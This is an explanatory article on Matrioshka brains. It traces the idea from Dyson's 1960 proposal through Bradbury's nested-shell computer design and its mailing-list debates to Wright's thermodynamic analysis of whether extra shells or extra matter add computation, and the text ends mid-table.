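# Matrioshka Brains and the Dismantling of the Planets in Accelerando

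## What are a Dyson sphere, computronium and a Matrioshka brain?

A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a solar system, made of shells of computing machinery nested around a star like the Russian dolls it is named after. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell further out runs on the heat given off by the one inside it. The idea developed on futurist mailing lists in the late 1990s and has since appeared in science fiction and, more briefly, in the astronomical literature.

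The name "Matrioshka brain" comes from Robert Bradbury (1956–2011), an American computer scientist and technology writer. In a July 1999 mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, he remarked that an idea needs a cool name to become popular, as black holes had shown, and offered this one for what he believed to be the best possible computer. A longer manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), followed two weeks later. It never went through peer review, and Bradbury (December 1999) warned one admiring reader that it was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. Jason Wright (2020), an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University who reviewed the theory of Dyson spheres, counts it as notable grey literature.

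Many readers will instead know the idea from *Accelerando* (2005), a novel by the British writer Charles Stross. It combines nine stories that *Asimov's Science Fiction* published between 2001 and 2004. Over the course of the novel, posthuman minds take the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain around the Sun.

### Dyson's proposal

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, turned the idea of surrounding a star into a scientific proposal in 1960. He credited the original idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). Dyson wanted a way to find extraterrestrials. Two other physicists, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, had just suggested listening for radio signals, which works only if somebody transmits. *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* instead proposed looking for infrared radiation, which a civilisation around a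 star would give off whether or not it wanted contact.

Dyson used our solar system as a model and argued that the supply of matter and energy would eventually limit an industrial species' growth. Humanity in 1960 used, on a generous estimate, about 10¹³ watts, while the Sun puts out roughly 4 × 10²⁶. But growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies an economy by 10¹² in about 3,000 years, a short time in the life of a star. The matter could come from Jupiter. Taking the planet apart and rearranging it would require about 10³⁷ joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would form a layer 2 to 3 metres thick, with two tonnes per square metre. Dyson thought this was enough for a comfortable habitat and all the machinery needed to use the sunlight falling on its inner side.

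Such a sphere would be detectable by its heat. Whatever its inhabitants do with the sunlight, nearly all of it ends up as heat, and the sphere warms until it radiates as much power as it absorbs. In place of the star, a distant astronomer would see a dark object as wide as a planet's orbit, radiating as much power as the star but in the infrared. Dyson estimated that the surface would be at 200 to 300 K (kelvin, degrees above absolute zero) and would radiate at wavelengths around 10 microns. A black surface of area A at temperature T radiates a power of σAT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. For the Sun's output and a shell at twice the Earth's distance, this gives about 278 K, a little above freezing. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* retells the argument with the shell at the Earth's own orbit, where the same formula gives about 393 K, or 120 °C.

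Dyson's figures are decent evidence that the matter and energy exist in the right proportions. The claim that anyone would use them depends on a separate premise, that population and industry keep growing until they reach a physical limit. He called this growth "Malthusian pressures" and expected it, barring accidents, to bring any intelligent species to this point within a few thousand years of industrialising. He wrote that he was describing what may have happened in other systems, without forecasting what would happen in ours.

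### Why a swarm and not a solid shell

Some readers took Dyson's word "shell" to mean a solid structure. Answering letters later in 1960, he explained that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". Wright explains in detail why a solid shell or ring is mechanically impossible.

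A hollow sphere and a star inside it do not hold each other in place. The gravity of a uniform sphere cancels out everywhere inside it, so neither the sphere nor the star exerts a net pull on the other. The pressure of sunlight on the inner surface also cancels out. If an outside body nudged the sphere, it would drift and eventually hit the star unless engines corrected its course.

It would probably collapse before that. A planet stays out of the Sun because it moves sideways fast enough to keep missing it, but a closed shell cannot do this everywhere, since even a spinning shell is stationary at its poles. The material there has to hold itself up like a dome, and a dome that thin buckles. To prevent this, the material needs an elastic modulus (a measure of stiffness) of at least GMρ/ΔR, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the star, ρ the density of the shell and ΔR its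 thickness. The radius is not in the formula, so changing the sphere's size does not help. For a shell 10 metres thick with the density of water, the required stiffness is nine orders of magnitude greater than that of carbyne, which Wright gives as the strongest known material. Making the shell thicker and less dense does not work either, because at 100 kilometres thick and a tenth of the density of water, a sphere at the Earth's distance would weigh 1.4 times as much as the Sun and would buckle under its own gravity.

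Each piece of a swarm orbits the star independently, as a planet does, so there is no dome to support. "Dyson sphere" is now the general term for any set of structures that captures most of a star's light. A shell is one layer of a Dyson sphere, and any shell that someone could build would be a swarm.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, apparently the first to use the term "Dyson sphere" in print, proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the energy they control: that of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). A civilisation that built a complete Dyson sphere would be Type II. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, well short of the 10¹⁶ that later writers set as the mark for Type I.

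### Computronium

Dyson imagined his sphere as a place to live and called it an artificial biosphere. Turning it into a computer would require filling it with matter that computes, usually called computronium.

The word "computronium" began with more modest work by Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They worked on cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each update their own state by looking at their neighbours. Such a grid can imitate a flowing gas or a growing crystal quite directly, because neighbouring points in the material become neighbouring cells in the machine. This led them to the notion of "programmable matter", a block of tiny identical processors that a program could make behave like almost any physical object. *Science* reported on the idea in August 1991 under the headline "Speculating in Precious Computronium".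 In his curriculum vitae, Toffoli (2021) lists the CAM-8, a physical machine that he and Margolus developed between 1987 and 1993, as an embodiment of programmable matter. He calls its architecture "indefinitely scalable", meaning that more cells can always be added without redesigning it.

By the late 1990s, Margolus was thinking about computing power as well as simulation. In *Crystalline Computation* (1998), he predicted that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be large crystals of identical computing elements, because identical parts are easier to design, build, test and control. With molecule-sized elements, he wrote, a small chunk of computronium would have more memory and processing power than all the computers then in the world.

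Futurists who adopted the word kept the idea of powerful computing matter but dropped the requirement that it be a crystal. In November 1998 a member of a mailing list asked Eugene Leitl, who had been using "computronium" for optimised computing matter in general, whether he had coined it. Leitl (1998) replied with the passage from Margolus. The word was therefore already in use both for a particular architecture and for whatever arrangement of a given mass makes the best computer. Bradbury and Stross use the second meaning, in which computronium is matter arranged to do as much computing as its mass and energy supply allow. It need not be a single substance, and Bradbury expected each shell to use a different kind, suited to the temperature at its distance from the star.

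This makes the word "computronium" convenient but imprecise. Margolus's crystal was a design that an engineer could criticise, whereas "the best computer that this much matter can make" describes something nobody has identified. Using the word does not show that matter can come close to the performance a writer has in mind.

### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

Bradbury proposed his design as a replacement for an earlier one, the Jupiter brain, which is a single compact computer the size of a planet. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, thinks the name probably came from Perry Metzger, and explains why the design is compact. No signal travels faster than light, and the faster a computer's parts run, the more cycles they go through while a signal crosses the machine. A fast computer therefore works best if it is small. Gravity also limits the size,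 since a solid ball of diamond much more than about 9,760 kilometres in radius, somewhat larger than the Earth, would crush the chemical bonds at its centre. Light crosses a ball of that size in about 0.07 seconds, but takes nearly 17 minutes to cross a Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit.

A compact machine is fast but hard to cool. Bradbury called Jupiter brains obsolete because an object the size of Jupiter could not use a star's full power without melting, and because pumping coolant through so large a body would consume much of its energy. The first objection is correct, since Jupiter's surface would have to be around 18,000 K, about three times as hot as the Sun's, to radiate the Sun's entire output. But a planet-sized machine that used less power could stay cool, and Bradbury allowed that a Jupiter brain might be the quickest design for a limited set of problems. A Matrioshka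 brain is slower but has more capacity, because its parts are spread over an area large enough to capture all of the star's light and get rid of the heat.

In the writings of this circle, and in Stross's novel, a major reason to want so much computing power is that people would live in it as uploads, which are minds copied from brains and run on computers. Sandberg argues that beings who exist as software would need fewer resources than biological ones and could alter themselves more easily, and that the machine they run on would limit them as a body does now. On this view, more computing power means room for more minds, or for faster and larger ones. Even if the shells are physically possible, it may not be possible to copy a mind faithfully.

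### What a computation costs in heat

Two results from thermodynamics limit how much a star-powered computer can do. One is the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit may be in either of two states, and erasing the bit forces it into one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the cell must give off enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. At temperature T, erasing one bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

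At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (joules per second), so a machine at 300 K that spent all of it on erasing bits could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. The energy needed per bit is proportional to T, so a machine at 150 K could erase twice as many with the same power.

The limit applies to erasing bits, not to all computation. An ordinary logic gate takes in two bits and outputs one, so it loses information each time it operates. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits and could in principle use less energy. Wright considers it unsettled whether such techniques can get past the limit, and Sandberg points out that even a reversible computer has to correct its errors, which uses energy.

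The other result, the Carnot efficiency, is the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work. For an engine that takes in heat at a temperature T(hot) and releases the rest at T(cold), this fraction is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot). The Sun's surface is at 5,772 K and a shell at the Earth's distance would be at about 390 K, so the shell could turn at most 93 per cent of the sunlight into work.

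The same formula explains how the heat from one shell can drive another. The work done by the machines in the first shell ends up as heat, so the shell radiates outward all the power it took in, now at 390 K. Its own machines can't run on this heat, because they are at the same temperature and an engine needs somewhere colder to send its waste heat. By Carnot's formula, a second shell further out, at 200 K, could turn up to 49 per cent of the heat it receives from the first into work. It then radiates the same power at 200 K, which a third, colder shell can use. The temperature drops at each step, so the sequence has to stop near the temperature of the surrounding space, which Wright puts at about 4 K in the Sun's neighbourhood.

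## How did Robert Bradbury propose to turn a solar system into a computer?

Bradbury turned this sequence of falling temperatures into a design. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Robert J. Bradbury*, he introduced the idea in late 1997, in discussions of Jupiter brains. In the manuscript of July 1999, which he later revised, Bradbury describes a computer built from microelectronic or nanoscale components. It would use the star's output, which he rounds to 10²⁶ watts, and the solar system's usable building material, about 10²⁶ kilograms, or 17 times the mass of the Earth. When he announced the name that same month, he estimated that the computer would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the thought capacity of the human population.

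### The parts of one unit

Each shell is a swarm of separate units with the same basic layout. A solar array faces the star and makes electricity to run a nanocomputer, a computer with working parts the size of molecules. A coolant loop carries heat from the nanocomputer to a radiator on the side facing away from the star. The units exchange data over optical links. In the outer shells, the array collects infrared radiation from the next shell in instead of sunlight.

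Bradbury took the nanocomputer from the American engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed machines built atom by atom. According to the figures Bradbury used, a Drexler computer of one cubic centimetre would consume 100 kilowatts, as much as fifty electric kettles, and would use tens of per cent of that to pump its own coolant. Larger computers would use a greater share for pumping. Bradbury (1999) explains in *Reversible computing & MBrains* that pumping the coolant harder eventually makes its flow turbulent, which takes much more power, and that the thicker material needed to hold the pressure conducts heat more slowly. He expected a computer the size of a planet to use more than 99.999 per cent of its power for pumping. This is his engineering reason for dividing the brain into small units and spreading them around the star.

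The units would also have to avoid colliding. Bradbury wrote in February 2000 that they would orbit almost edge to edge to catch all the light, and he had not settled how to keep them apart. Lightweight units might steer by the pressure of sunlight, as solar sails do, though he thought solar flares would then be a serious problem. Units heavy with coolant might need jets, or diamond cables strung between them.

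### How the material fixes a shell's orbit

A shell close to the star has short signal paths but runs hot. Bradbury therefore proposed placing each shell as close to the star as its material could tolerate. Diamond, aluminium oxide and titanium carbide withstand great heat and would go near the star. Conventional semiconductors such as silicon and gallium arsenide would go further out, and superconductors, which carry current without resistance but only when cold, would go near the edge. He doubted that Drexler's mechanical diamond computers would be best at every temperature, so the shells would use different kinds of computer as well as different materials.

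The Stefan–Boltzmann formula can be used to convert these temperatures into distances from the Sun. Bradbury calculated that diamond radiators could work at about 20 million kilometres, roughly a third of Mercury's distance. A shell there would be at about 1,080 K. The superconducting shells would have to be colder than 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, so they would have to be beyond 26 astronomical units (au, the Earth's distance from the Sun), not far short of Neptune.

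Bradbury later commented on Wikipedia's *Talk:Matrioshka brain* page, signing as "Robert", that he expected five to ten shells, ranging from inside Mercury's orbit to outside Pluto's. He thought the inner shells would do most of the computing and the outer ones would mostly store information. The same element could have different uses in different shells. Iron, for example, might be a liquid coolant in the hottest shells, part of the radiators in the middle ones and a magnetic storage material in the coldest.

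### Why the radiators outweigh the computers

The computers themselves need little matter. About 4 × 10²¹ of Drexler's one-centimetre machines would use the Sun's entire output. If each weighed as much as a cubic centimetre of diamond, 3.5 grams, together they would weigh 1.3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, less than a five-thousandth of the Moon. In a reply to Leitl in *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) concluded that the Moon or Mercury had enough mass for the computers, and that the "killer" was the mass of the radiators.

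A radiator at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area to shed the same heat, according to the Stefan–Boltzmann law. Bradbury assumed that collectors and radiators would weigh about 1 kilogram per square metre, which he called reasonable although he had no design for them. The table applies that figure to a shell radiating the Sun's entire output.

| Temperature of the shell | Distance from the Sun | Radiator for one 100-kilowatt computer | Mass of the whole shell |
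|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 au | 1.8 m² | 7 × 10²¹ kg, a tenth of the Moon |
| 400 K | 1 au | 69 m² | 2.6 × 10²³ kg, four-fifths of Mercury |
| 200 K | 4 au | 1,100 m² | 4.2 × 10²⁴ kg, most of Venus |
| 100 K | 15 au | 18,000 m² | 7 × 10²⁵ kg, 11 Earths |
| 50 K | 62 au | 280,000 m² | 1.1 × 10²⁷ kg, 180 Earths |

At this weight, Bradbury's whole budget of 10²⁶ kilograms would make a single shell at about 90 K, near the orbit of Uranus. A much colder shell would need lighter radiators. At 30 K around the present Sun, a shell could weigh no more than 12 grams per square metre. Bradbury did imagine structures this thin when he wrote in 2001 of solar sails carrying computers a micron thick. A micron of diamond weighs only 3.5 grams per square metre. But he also held that coolant and radiators make up most of a unit's mass, and a sheet a micron thick has hardly any room for coolant. He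 knew this work was unfinished, and told Leitl that he would model a real nanocomputer with a real radiator when he had time.

### Which elements run short

Each shell needs particular elements, which a budget in kilograms doesn't show. Bradbury suspected that the supply of material, rather than sunlight, would limit a gallium arsenide shell. Tungsten resists heat very well but is rare. He also worried about the supply of copper and niobium, which the mass drivers would need for their superconducting coils. These electromagnetic launchers would throw pieces of Mercury into space.

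Bradbury suggested taking carbon from the carbon dioxide in Venus's atmosphere, which contains about 1.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of carbon, ten times what the computers in the calculation above would need. A diamond shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, at 1 kilogram per square metre, would need 2,000 times as much carbon as that atmosphere holds, so most of the radiators would have to be made of more common materials, such as oxides of iron and aluminium, or of carbon from the outer solar system. Bradbury expected a long rearrangement in which carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and aluminium would move towards the Sun, and iron, cobalt and titanium would move away from it.

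### The order of construction

The manuscript starts with the solar collectors because they power everything else. Bradbury estimated that they would take roughly 10²¹ kilograms of material and compared this with the bodies that could supply it. The figure is less than half the mass of the asteroid belt, about a seventieth of the Moon's and a three-hundredth of Mercury's. The estimate assumes very light collectors. If they weighed 1 kilogram per square metre, as in his mailing-list posts, collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would total about 4 × 10²² kilograms, far more than the asteroid belt contains but only an eighth of Mercury's mass.

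Bradbury estimated that, with the Sun's full output available, dismantling the asteroids, moons and minor planets would take about 20 years, and the gas giants 10 to 1,000 years. In the posts he gave more precise times and put Mercury first. Leitl (1999) quoted him in *SPACE* as saying that it would take about 11 days to dismantle Mercury and capture all of the Sun's power, then 12 years to dismantle everything except Saturn and Jupiter, which would take about 60 and 600 years. By April 2000 Bradbury thought that Mercury, Venus, the asteroids and perhaps the Moon or Mars could in theory be reorganised in about a year. He wrote that "Dyson picked the wrong planet" and called the disassembly of Jupiter an "afterthought".

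Mercury's advantage is its strong sunlight. Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, proposed that machines on the planet would build and launch solar collectors, which would beam power back down to build and launch more. Because the number of collectors would grow exponentially, having plenty of energy at the start would save a lot of time. The asteroids are easier to take apart, because they have little gravity and a lot of surface for their volume, but most get much less sunlight. He wrote that the speed would be limited by how thin the collectors could be and how long it would take to move them to the far side of the Sun. He had also written a simulation of the dismantling, which ran quickly for the small planets but needed many hours of computer time for Jupiter.

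The 11-day timescale depends on machines that copy themselves very fast. If they start with a total mass of 1,000 tonnes and have to grow to the 4 × 10²² kilograms of the heavier collectors, they must double 55 times, or once every five hours at the slowest. Bradbury expected such machines because he expected nanoassembly, the construction of objects atom by atom, to arrive between 2010 and 2015. It did not, and no general-purpose assembler exists in 2026.

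The delay in nanoassembly invalidates Bradbury's dates and his figure of 11 days, but it affects his other estimates less. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take 55 years, which is still brief in astronomical terms. The time needed to dismantle Jupiter depends mainly on the Sun's power, and his 600 years is close to the 800 that follow from Dyson's estimate. The temperatures and masses of the shells follow from the physics of radiation. The manuscript also describes a route that doesn't need nanoassembly, in which silicon manufacturing would produce a Matrioshka brain by about 2250, using most of the silicon in Venus.

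Bradbury's proposal depended on self-replication. In July 1999 he pointed to a NASA study that worked out self-replicating factories of ordinary size. Robert Freitas, who worked on the study, had told him that nanotechnology's advantage was a lower "parts count". A factory that works with atoms needs only 10 to 15 elements as parts, whereas a self-replicating factory of ordinary size has to make every type of component it contains. In April 2000 Bradbury wrote that self-replicating programmable machines would be enough even without true nanoassembly. Nobody has built a fully self-replicating factory of either kind, and self-replication matters more to the proposal than the missed dates do.

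### Leitl's objection about heat

Leitl accepted nanotechnology for the sake of argument but still found 11 days too fast. He pointed out that Mercury already receives intense sunlight, and he doubted that delicate machinery on its surface could survive ten times as much. Bradbury's limits on the collectors' thickness and travel time seemed irrelevant to him because the real bottleneck was how much heat the planet's surface could bear. He also asked how anyone would catch a stream of evaporated planet that might amount to a megatonne or even a gigatonne per second.

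Bradbury replied that Leitl had underestimated the stream, which would average about 10¹⁷ kilograms (100,000 gigatonnes) per second. Collectors in a sphere 100,000 kilometres in radius around Mercury would have to handle only 1 kilogram per square metre per second, and the vapour would condense on them the way dust condensed in the young solar system. This would also sort the elements, because different ones would settle at different distances.

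Bradbury admitted that he had "glossed over" the problem of heat, and he offered several remedies. Power beamed at a single well-chosen wavelength could be converted to electricity at 70 to 90 per cent efficiency. The planet could absorb some of the waste heat, which would soften the rock and make it easier to mine, and the launched material could carry off more. Machines could also raise radiators above the surface on diamond towers and keep extending them as the power increased.

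Leitl was right about the bottleneck. If 10 per cent of the power turned into heat, and Mercury's bare surface had to radiate that heat at 1,000 K, lifting the planet's material against its own gravity would take around 1,500 years. Finishing in 11 days with the same losses would require radiators with the area of a sphere about as wide as the Moon's orbit. Bradbury's towers could in principle supply that area, but the radiators would then be the largest part of the job, and his 11-day estimate left them out.

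### The objection from reversible computing

In December 1999 two readers questioned whether a computer needed so many radiators. Jeff Davis suggested superconducting machinery, which conducts electricity without resistance and so might produce almost no waste heat. Bradbury answered that resistance was a minor issue, because the unavoidable heat comes from erasing bits. He first credited this idea to the wrong theorists, then corrected himself the same day, citing Landauer's 1961 paper. Bradbury (2006) was still correcting others in *Singularity heat waste*, where he insisted that the heat has nothing to do with semiconductors.

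Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the same list, called the nested design inefficient because each computing element polluted all the others with waste heat. He proposed a core that would compute reversibly, never erasing anything, and send unwanted bits to erasure sites at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. The core could then be a single very cold sphere, with energy collection, computing and erasure each in a separate place.

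Bradbury rejected the charge of pollution. His shells radiate only outward, so each one's waste heat powers the next, and the problem would arise only if brains around different stars warmed each other. He had not considered the black holes, which he found "very interesting". His main reply was that computronium packed into a solid cubic metre could not run for long. Drexler had calculated that mechanical computers running at 1 gigahertz would give off about 10¹² watts per cubic metre, more than any possible cooling could remove. Cooling a sphere below 2.7 K, the temperature of empty space, would take still more energy.

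He also pointed out that a reversible computer has to either undo its calculations, which takes time, or keep intermediate results, which takes more circuitry, and larger circuits are slower. Drexler's design was already reversible and lost only a little energy to friction.

This reply rules out a dense sphere that runs at full speed, but not a slower one, which would give off less heat per second by spreading its operations over more time. Bradbury had conceded much of this to Davis earlier that day. He wrote that a group of cold, planet-sized computers running on far less than the Sun's output would be a reasonable design for problems that need fast communication more than total processing power. He thought the best architecture depended on what the machine was meant to think about.

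### Three stages

In the manuscript, the brain would start hot and small, near the star, and become cooler and larger as it aged. In the last stage it would operate below 30 K at about 5 au, using matter lifted out of the star. Bradbury told Davis that older brains would be colder because their outer layers would switch to long-term storage.

A shell 5 au from the present Sun would be at about 176 K. It would cool to 30 K only if the Sun's output fell below a thousandth of its present value. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass emits about that much, so the last stage involves removing most of the Sun.

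His later comments on Wikipedia describe a milder version. After using the planets, the builders would lift material from the Sun, keep the heavier elements and probably return the hydrogen and helium. He expected this to slow the Sun's fusion and make it smaller and cooler, so that the units could move inward. But heavy elements make up less than 2 per cent of the Sun, so it would keep nearly all its mass and could not become a thousand times fainter. The heavy elements would provide roughly 3 × 10²⁸ kilograms of building material, or 300 times the budget in the manuscript. That is enough for a shell at 30 K, even at 1 kilogram per square metre, but at the Sun's present brightness the shell would have to be 170 au away.

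### What he thought could be left alone

Bradbury's manuscript is more restrained than most retellings, in which the builders use everything. He calls the computational gain from dismantling the gas giants marginal, although most of his 10²⁶ kilograms would have to come from them. The four rocky planets together have only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms. He also warns that growth and colonisation bring "diminishing thought returns", because signals take longer to cross a larger brain.

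Davis asked whether this meant that such minds would eventually stop consuming more. Bradbury said this was hard to predict. He said they could suspend themselves for long periods, using energy only for repairs, and that minds able to create variants of themselves in simulation might have no reason to reproduce outside the simulation.

Bradbury noted in a footnote to the manuscript that designs could let sunlight through to the Earth. This would take less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. But a complete shell inside the Earth's orbit would give off nearly all of the Sun's output as infrared radiation, and the Earth would receive about as much power from that as it now does from sunlight. With both, it would overheat badly. The builders would have to shade the Earth from the shell's heat as well as leave a gap for sunlight, or put all of their shells outside its orbit.

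Bradbury himself wanted to go further than his design. In April 2000 Greg Burch, another member of the list, asked whether Mercury and Venus might be spared for a while, out of curiosity and "aesthetic nostalgia". Bradbury answered that Mercury had "got to go", because of its strong sunlight and convenient position. He thought that collecting power would require little beyond Mercury, but he did not want to agree to spare the other planets, since anyone who kept them for settlers might later want to build new planets from the spare material. As a compromise, he suggested recording the planets' surfaces in molecular detail before dismantling them, so that people could visit simulations, but he noted that storing the recordings would need memory, which would also have to be made from planets.

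Bradbury had a moral reason for wanting to build the computers quickly. They would hold uploads and backup copies of people, and he believed that speed would save the greatest number of those then alive. He thought it "unconscionable" to explore the solar system at the expense of that goal. He accepted Burch's aesthetic argument but asked for a "rational" one for leaving useful computronium at the bottom of a gravity well.

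## Does another shell, or more matter, buy more computation?

Bradbury wanted the planets for their material, and he nested the shells so that each could use the heat of the one inside it. Both choices assume that a larger machine with more layers does more computing. Popular accounts, such as Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres*, repeat the point about layers without qualification: "More shells means less wasted energy". Bradbury himself warned that increasing the machine's size brings diminishing returns.

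In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) calculated the most that a Dyson sphere could do with its star's light. He concluded that nesting shells gains nothing for a computer working at the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release. He also found that extra matter gains little once a shell surrounds the star.

### How distance fixes a shell's temperature

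Wright begins with a single shell in a steady state, which radiates heat as fast as it absorbs starlight because it has nowhere to store the energy. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre receives about 1,360 joules per second. If a diamond sheet weighing 1 kilogram per square metre kept all this energy, it would have enough to vaporise after about half a day.

A star of radius R* and surface temperature T* radiates a power L = 4πR*²σT*⁴. A shell of radius R at temperature T radiates 4πR²σT⁴. In a steady state the two are equal, which gives:

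T = T*√(R*/R)

The temperature therefore depends only on the star and the shell's distance from it, and better machinery doesn't change it. The Sun's surface is at 5,772 K and 1 au is 215 times the Sun's radius, so a shell at 1 au has a temperature of 5,772/√215, or 394 K. A shell four times as far out is half as hot, at 197 K.

The formula assumes that the shell radiates only outward, but a real solar panel also radiates back towards the star. Wright avoids this with optical circulators, devices that let light in through one opening and send outgoing light through another. He offers them only to show that known physics allows the ideal case.

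### How many bits a shell can erase

Wright uses entropy to work out how much computing the shell can do, because as much energy leaves the shell as enters it. Sunlight carries little entropy per joule because it comes from a hot surface, while the heat from a cool shell carries much more. The difference limits how much the shell can compute, since each bit it erases adds k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

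A black surface at temperature T emits σT⁴ of energy and (4/3)σT³ of entropy per square metre per second, so each joule of its radiation carries an entropy of (4/3)/T. Starlight therefore brings entropy into the shell at a rate of (4/3)L/T*, and the shell's own radiation removes it at (4/3)L/T. Dividing the difference by k ln 2 gives r, the largest number of bits that the shell can erase per second:

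r = (4/3)(L / kT ln 2)(1 − T/T*)

The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency of an engine running between the star's temperature and the shell's. The rest of the formula is four-thirds of the number of bits that the power L could erase at temperature T.

That extra third is consistent with the Landauer limit, even though it implies that erasing a bit takes only three-quarters of kT ln 2 at the radiator's final temperature. Wright explains this by imagining a radiator that starts very cold and warms up as the computer delivers its heat in small portions. Each portion satisfies the limit at the radiator's temperature at that moment. Erasing a bit releases less heat at lower temperatures, so each joule in the early portions accounts for more erasures than a joule at the final temperature. Adding up all the portions gives the factor of 4/3. Physically, some of the heat goes into parts of the radiation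 that are effectively cooler than the surface emitting it.

With the Sun's output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, a shell at 1 au could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Wright's 2020 review gave roughly 10⁴⁷, using a formula that omitted the factor of 4/3. He corrected the formula in 2023.

### Why an inner shell cancels out

The formula for r is easier to use for nested shells in the form C(1/T − 1/T*), where C stands for (4/3)L/(k ln 2). An inner shell at temperature T₁ takes in light at T* and gives off heat at T₁. A second shell around it, at T₂, takes in that heat and gives off its own at T₂. Their computing rates are:

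r₁ = C(1/T₁ − 1/T*)

r₂ = C(1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

In the sum, the 1/T₁ terms cancel, leaving C(1/T₂ − 1/T*). The outer shell alone could do the same amount of computation if starlight fell on it directly.

Around the Sun, a shell at 1 au could erase 1.26 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, and a second shell at 4 au, running on the first one's heat, could erase another 1.36 × 10⁴⁷. A single shell at 4 au could match their total of 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, so adding the inner shell would move almost half of the computation inward without increasing the total.

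These figures assume ideal Carnot engines, which reach full efficiency only by running infinitely slowly, because heat needs a temperature difference to flow at any speed. For a more practical case, Wright uses the efficiency of a simple engine tuned for maximum power, 1 − √(T(cold)/T(hot)). With such engines, a single shell at 4 au could erase 2.2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Adding a shell at 1 au would reduce the total by about a fifth, to 1.8 × 10⁴⁷. These engines fall furthest short of the ideal over small temperature drops. Between 394 and 197 K they turn 29 per cent of the heat into work, compared with 50 per cent for a Carnot engine.

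Wright adds that every shell needs upkeep, such as steering its units and getting rid of their heat, so a builder would do best to build only one. He concludes that there is no reason to build inner shells for computing at the Landauer limit.

Bradbury's nested shells could still be useful, however. With ideal engines, an inner shell doesn't reduce total computing, and signals cross it faster, an advantage that Wright's formula doesn't include. A builder could work on problems that need quick answers close to the star and leave the rest to the outer shell. Builders who expanded a brain outward over time could also keep the old inner shells without loss if their engines were close to ideal.

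### When nesting does help

The result depends on the fact that erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, which lets the colder outer shell do the inner shell's share of the computing. Many activities don't take less energy in the cold. Lifting a weight takes the same energy at 200 K as at 400 K, and Wright gives the upkeep of living things as another example.

Work of this kind depends on the total energy that passes through the machines. The first shell can use L(1 − T₁/T*). That energy then turns into heat, and the second shell can reuse L(1 − T₂/T₁). No terms cancel when these amounts are added, and the sum can exceed the star's whole output because successive shells use the same energy. This breaks no law of physics, since the energy reaches each shell at a lower temperature than the one before.

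Wright works through an example with shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K around a star at 6,000 K. The shells use 0.83, 0.70, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.67 of the star's output respectively, a total of about 3.6 times the output. An infinite number of shells between 1,000 and 10 K would use only about 5.4 times the output, because adding shells within the same range leaves each with a smaller temperature drop. With the less efficient engines described above, the five shells would use about 2.3 times the output.

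Colder shells need far more material. The shell at 10 K needs 100 million times the area of the one at 1,000 K but contributes slightly less work. Around the Sun, the 10 K shell would have a radius of about 1,550 au. If it weighed one kilogram per square metre, as Bradbury assumed, its mass would be a third of the Sun's.

The first three shells would need far less material. At the same weight per square metre, their mass would be about 7 × 10²⁵ kilograms, which is within Bradbury's budget of 10²⁶ kilograms. Together they would use 2.2 times the star's output. Nearly all the mass would be in the shell at 100 K, which alone would use 0.98 of the output. Adding the two inner shells to this one would therefore more than double the work with about 1 per cent more material. This is a good argument for nesting, provided that the computers use the same energy per operation at any temperature.

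Present-day chips come close to that condition. The energy they use depends mainly on their voltage and the size of their circuits, and they use far more than the Landauer limit requires. Nvidia rates its B200, a data-centre chip in wide use in 2025, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit arithmetic operations per second for 1,000 watts. Each operation takes 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 150 million times the minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. An operation involves many logic gates, but even if it takes a thousand gate steps, which is only a rough guess, each step uses more than 100,000 times the minimum.

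Wright says that computing this far above the Landauer limit might justify a Matrioshka brain. But builders with such chips would gain far more by improving them. Three shells would slightly more than double their computing, whereas chips at the limit could multiply it by about 100,000, and inner shells would then add nothing. Nesting is therefore most useful in the odd case where builders can take planets apart but can't make efficient computers.

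### The fourth-root rule

If nesting doesn't help, the builders can still use their material to make a single shell larger and colder. The table gives the results for the Sun with ideal engines.

| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Area, compared with 1 au | Bits erased per second | Bits per unit of area, compared with 1 au |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 au | 1,000 K | 0.024 | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 15 |
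| 1 au | 394 K | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 4 au | 197 K | 16 | 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.13 |
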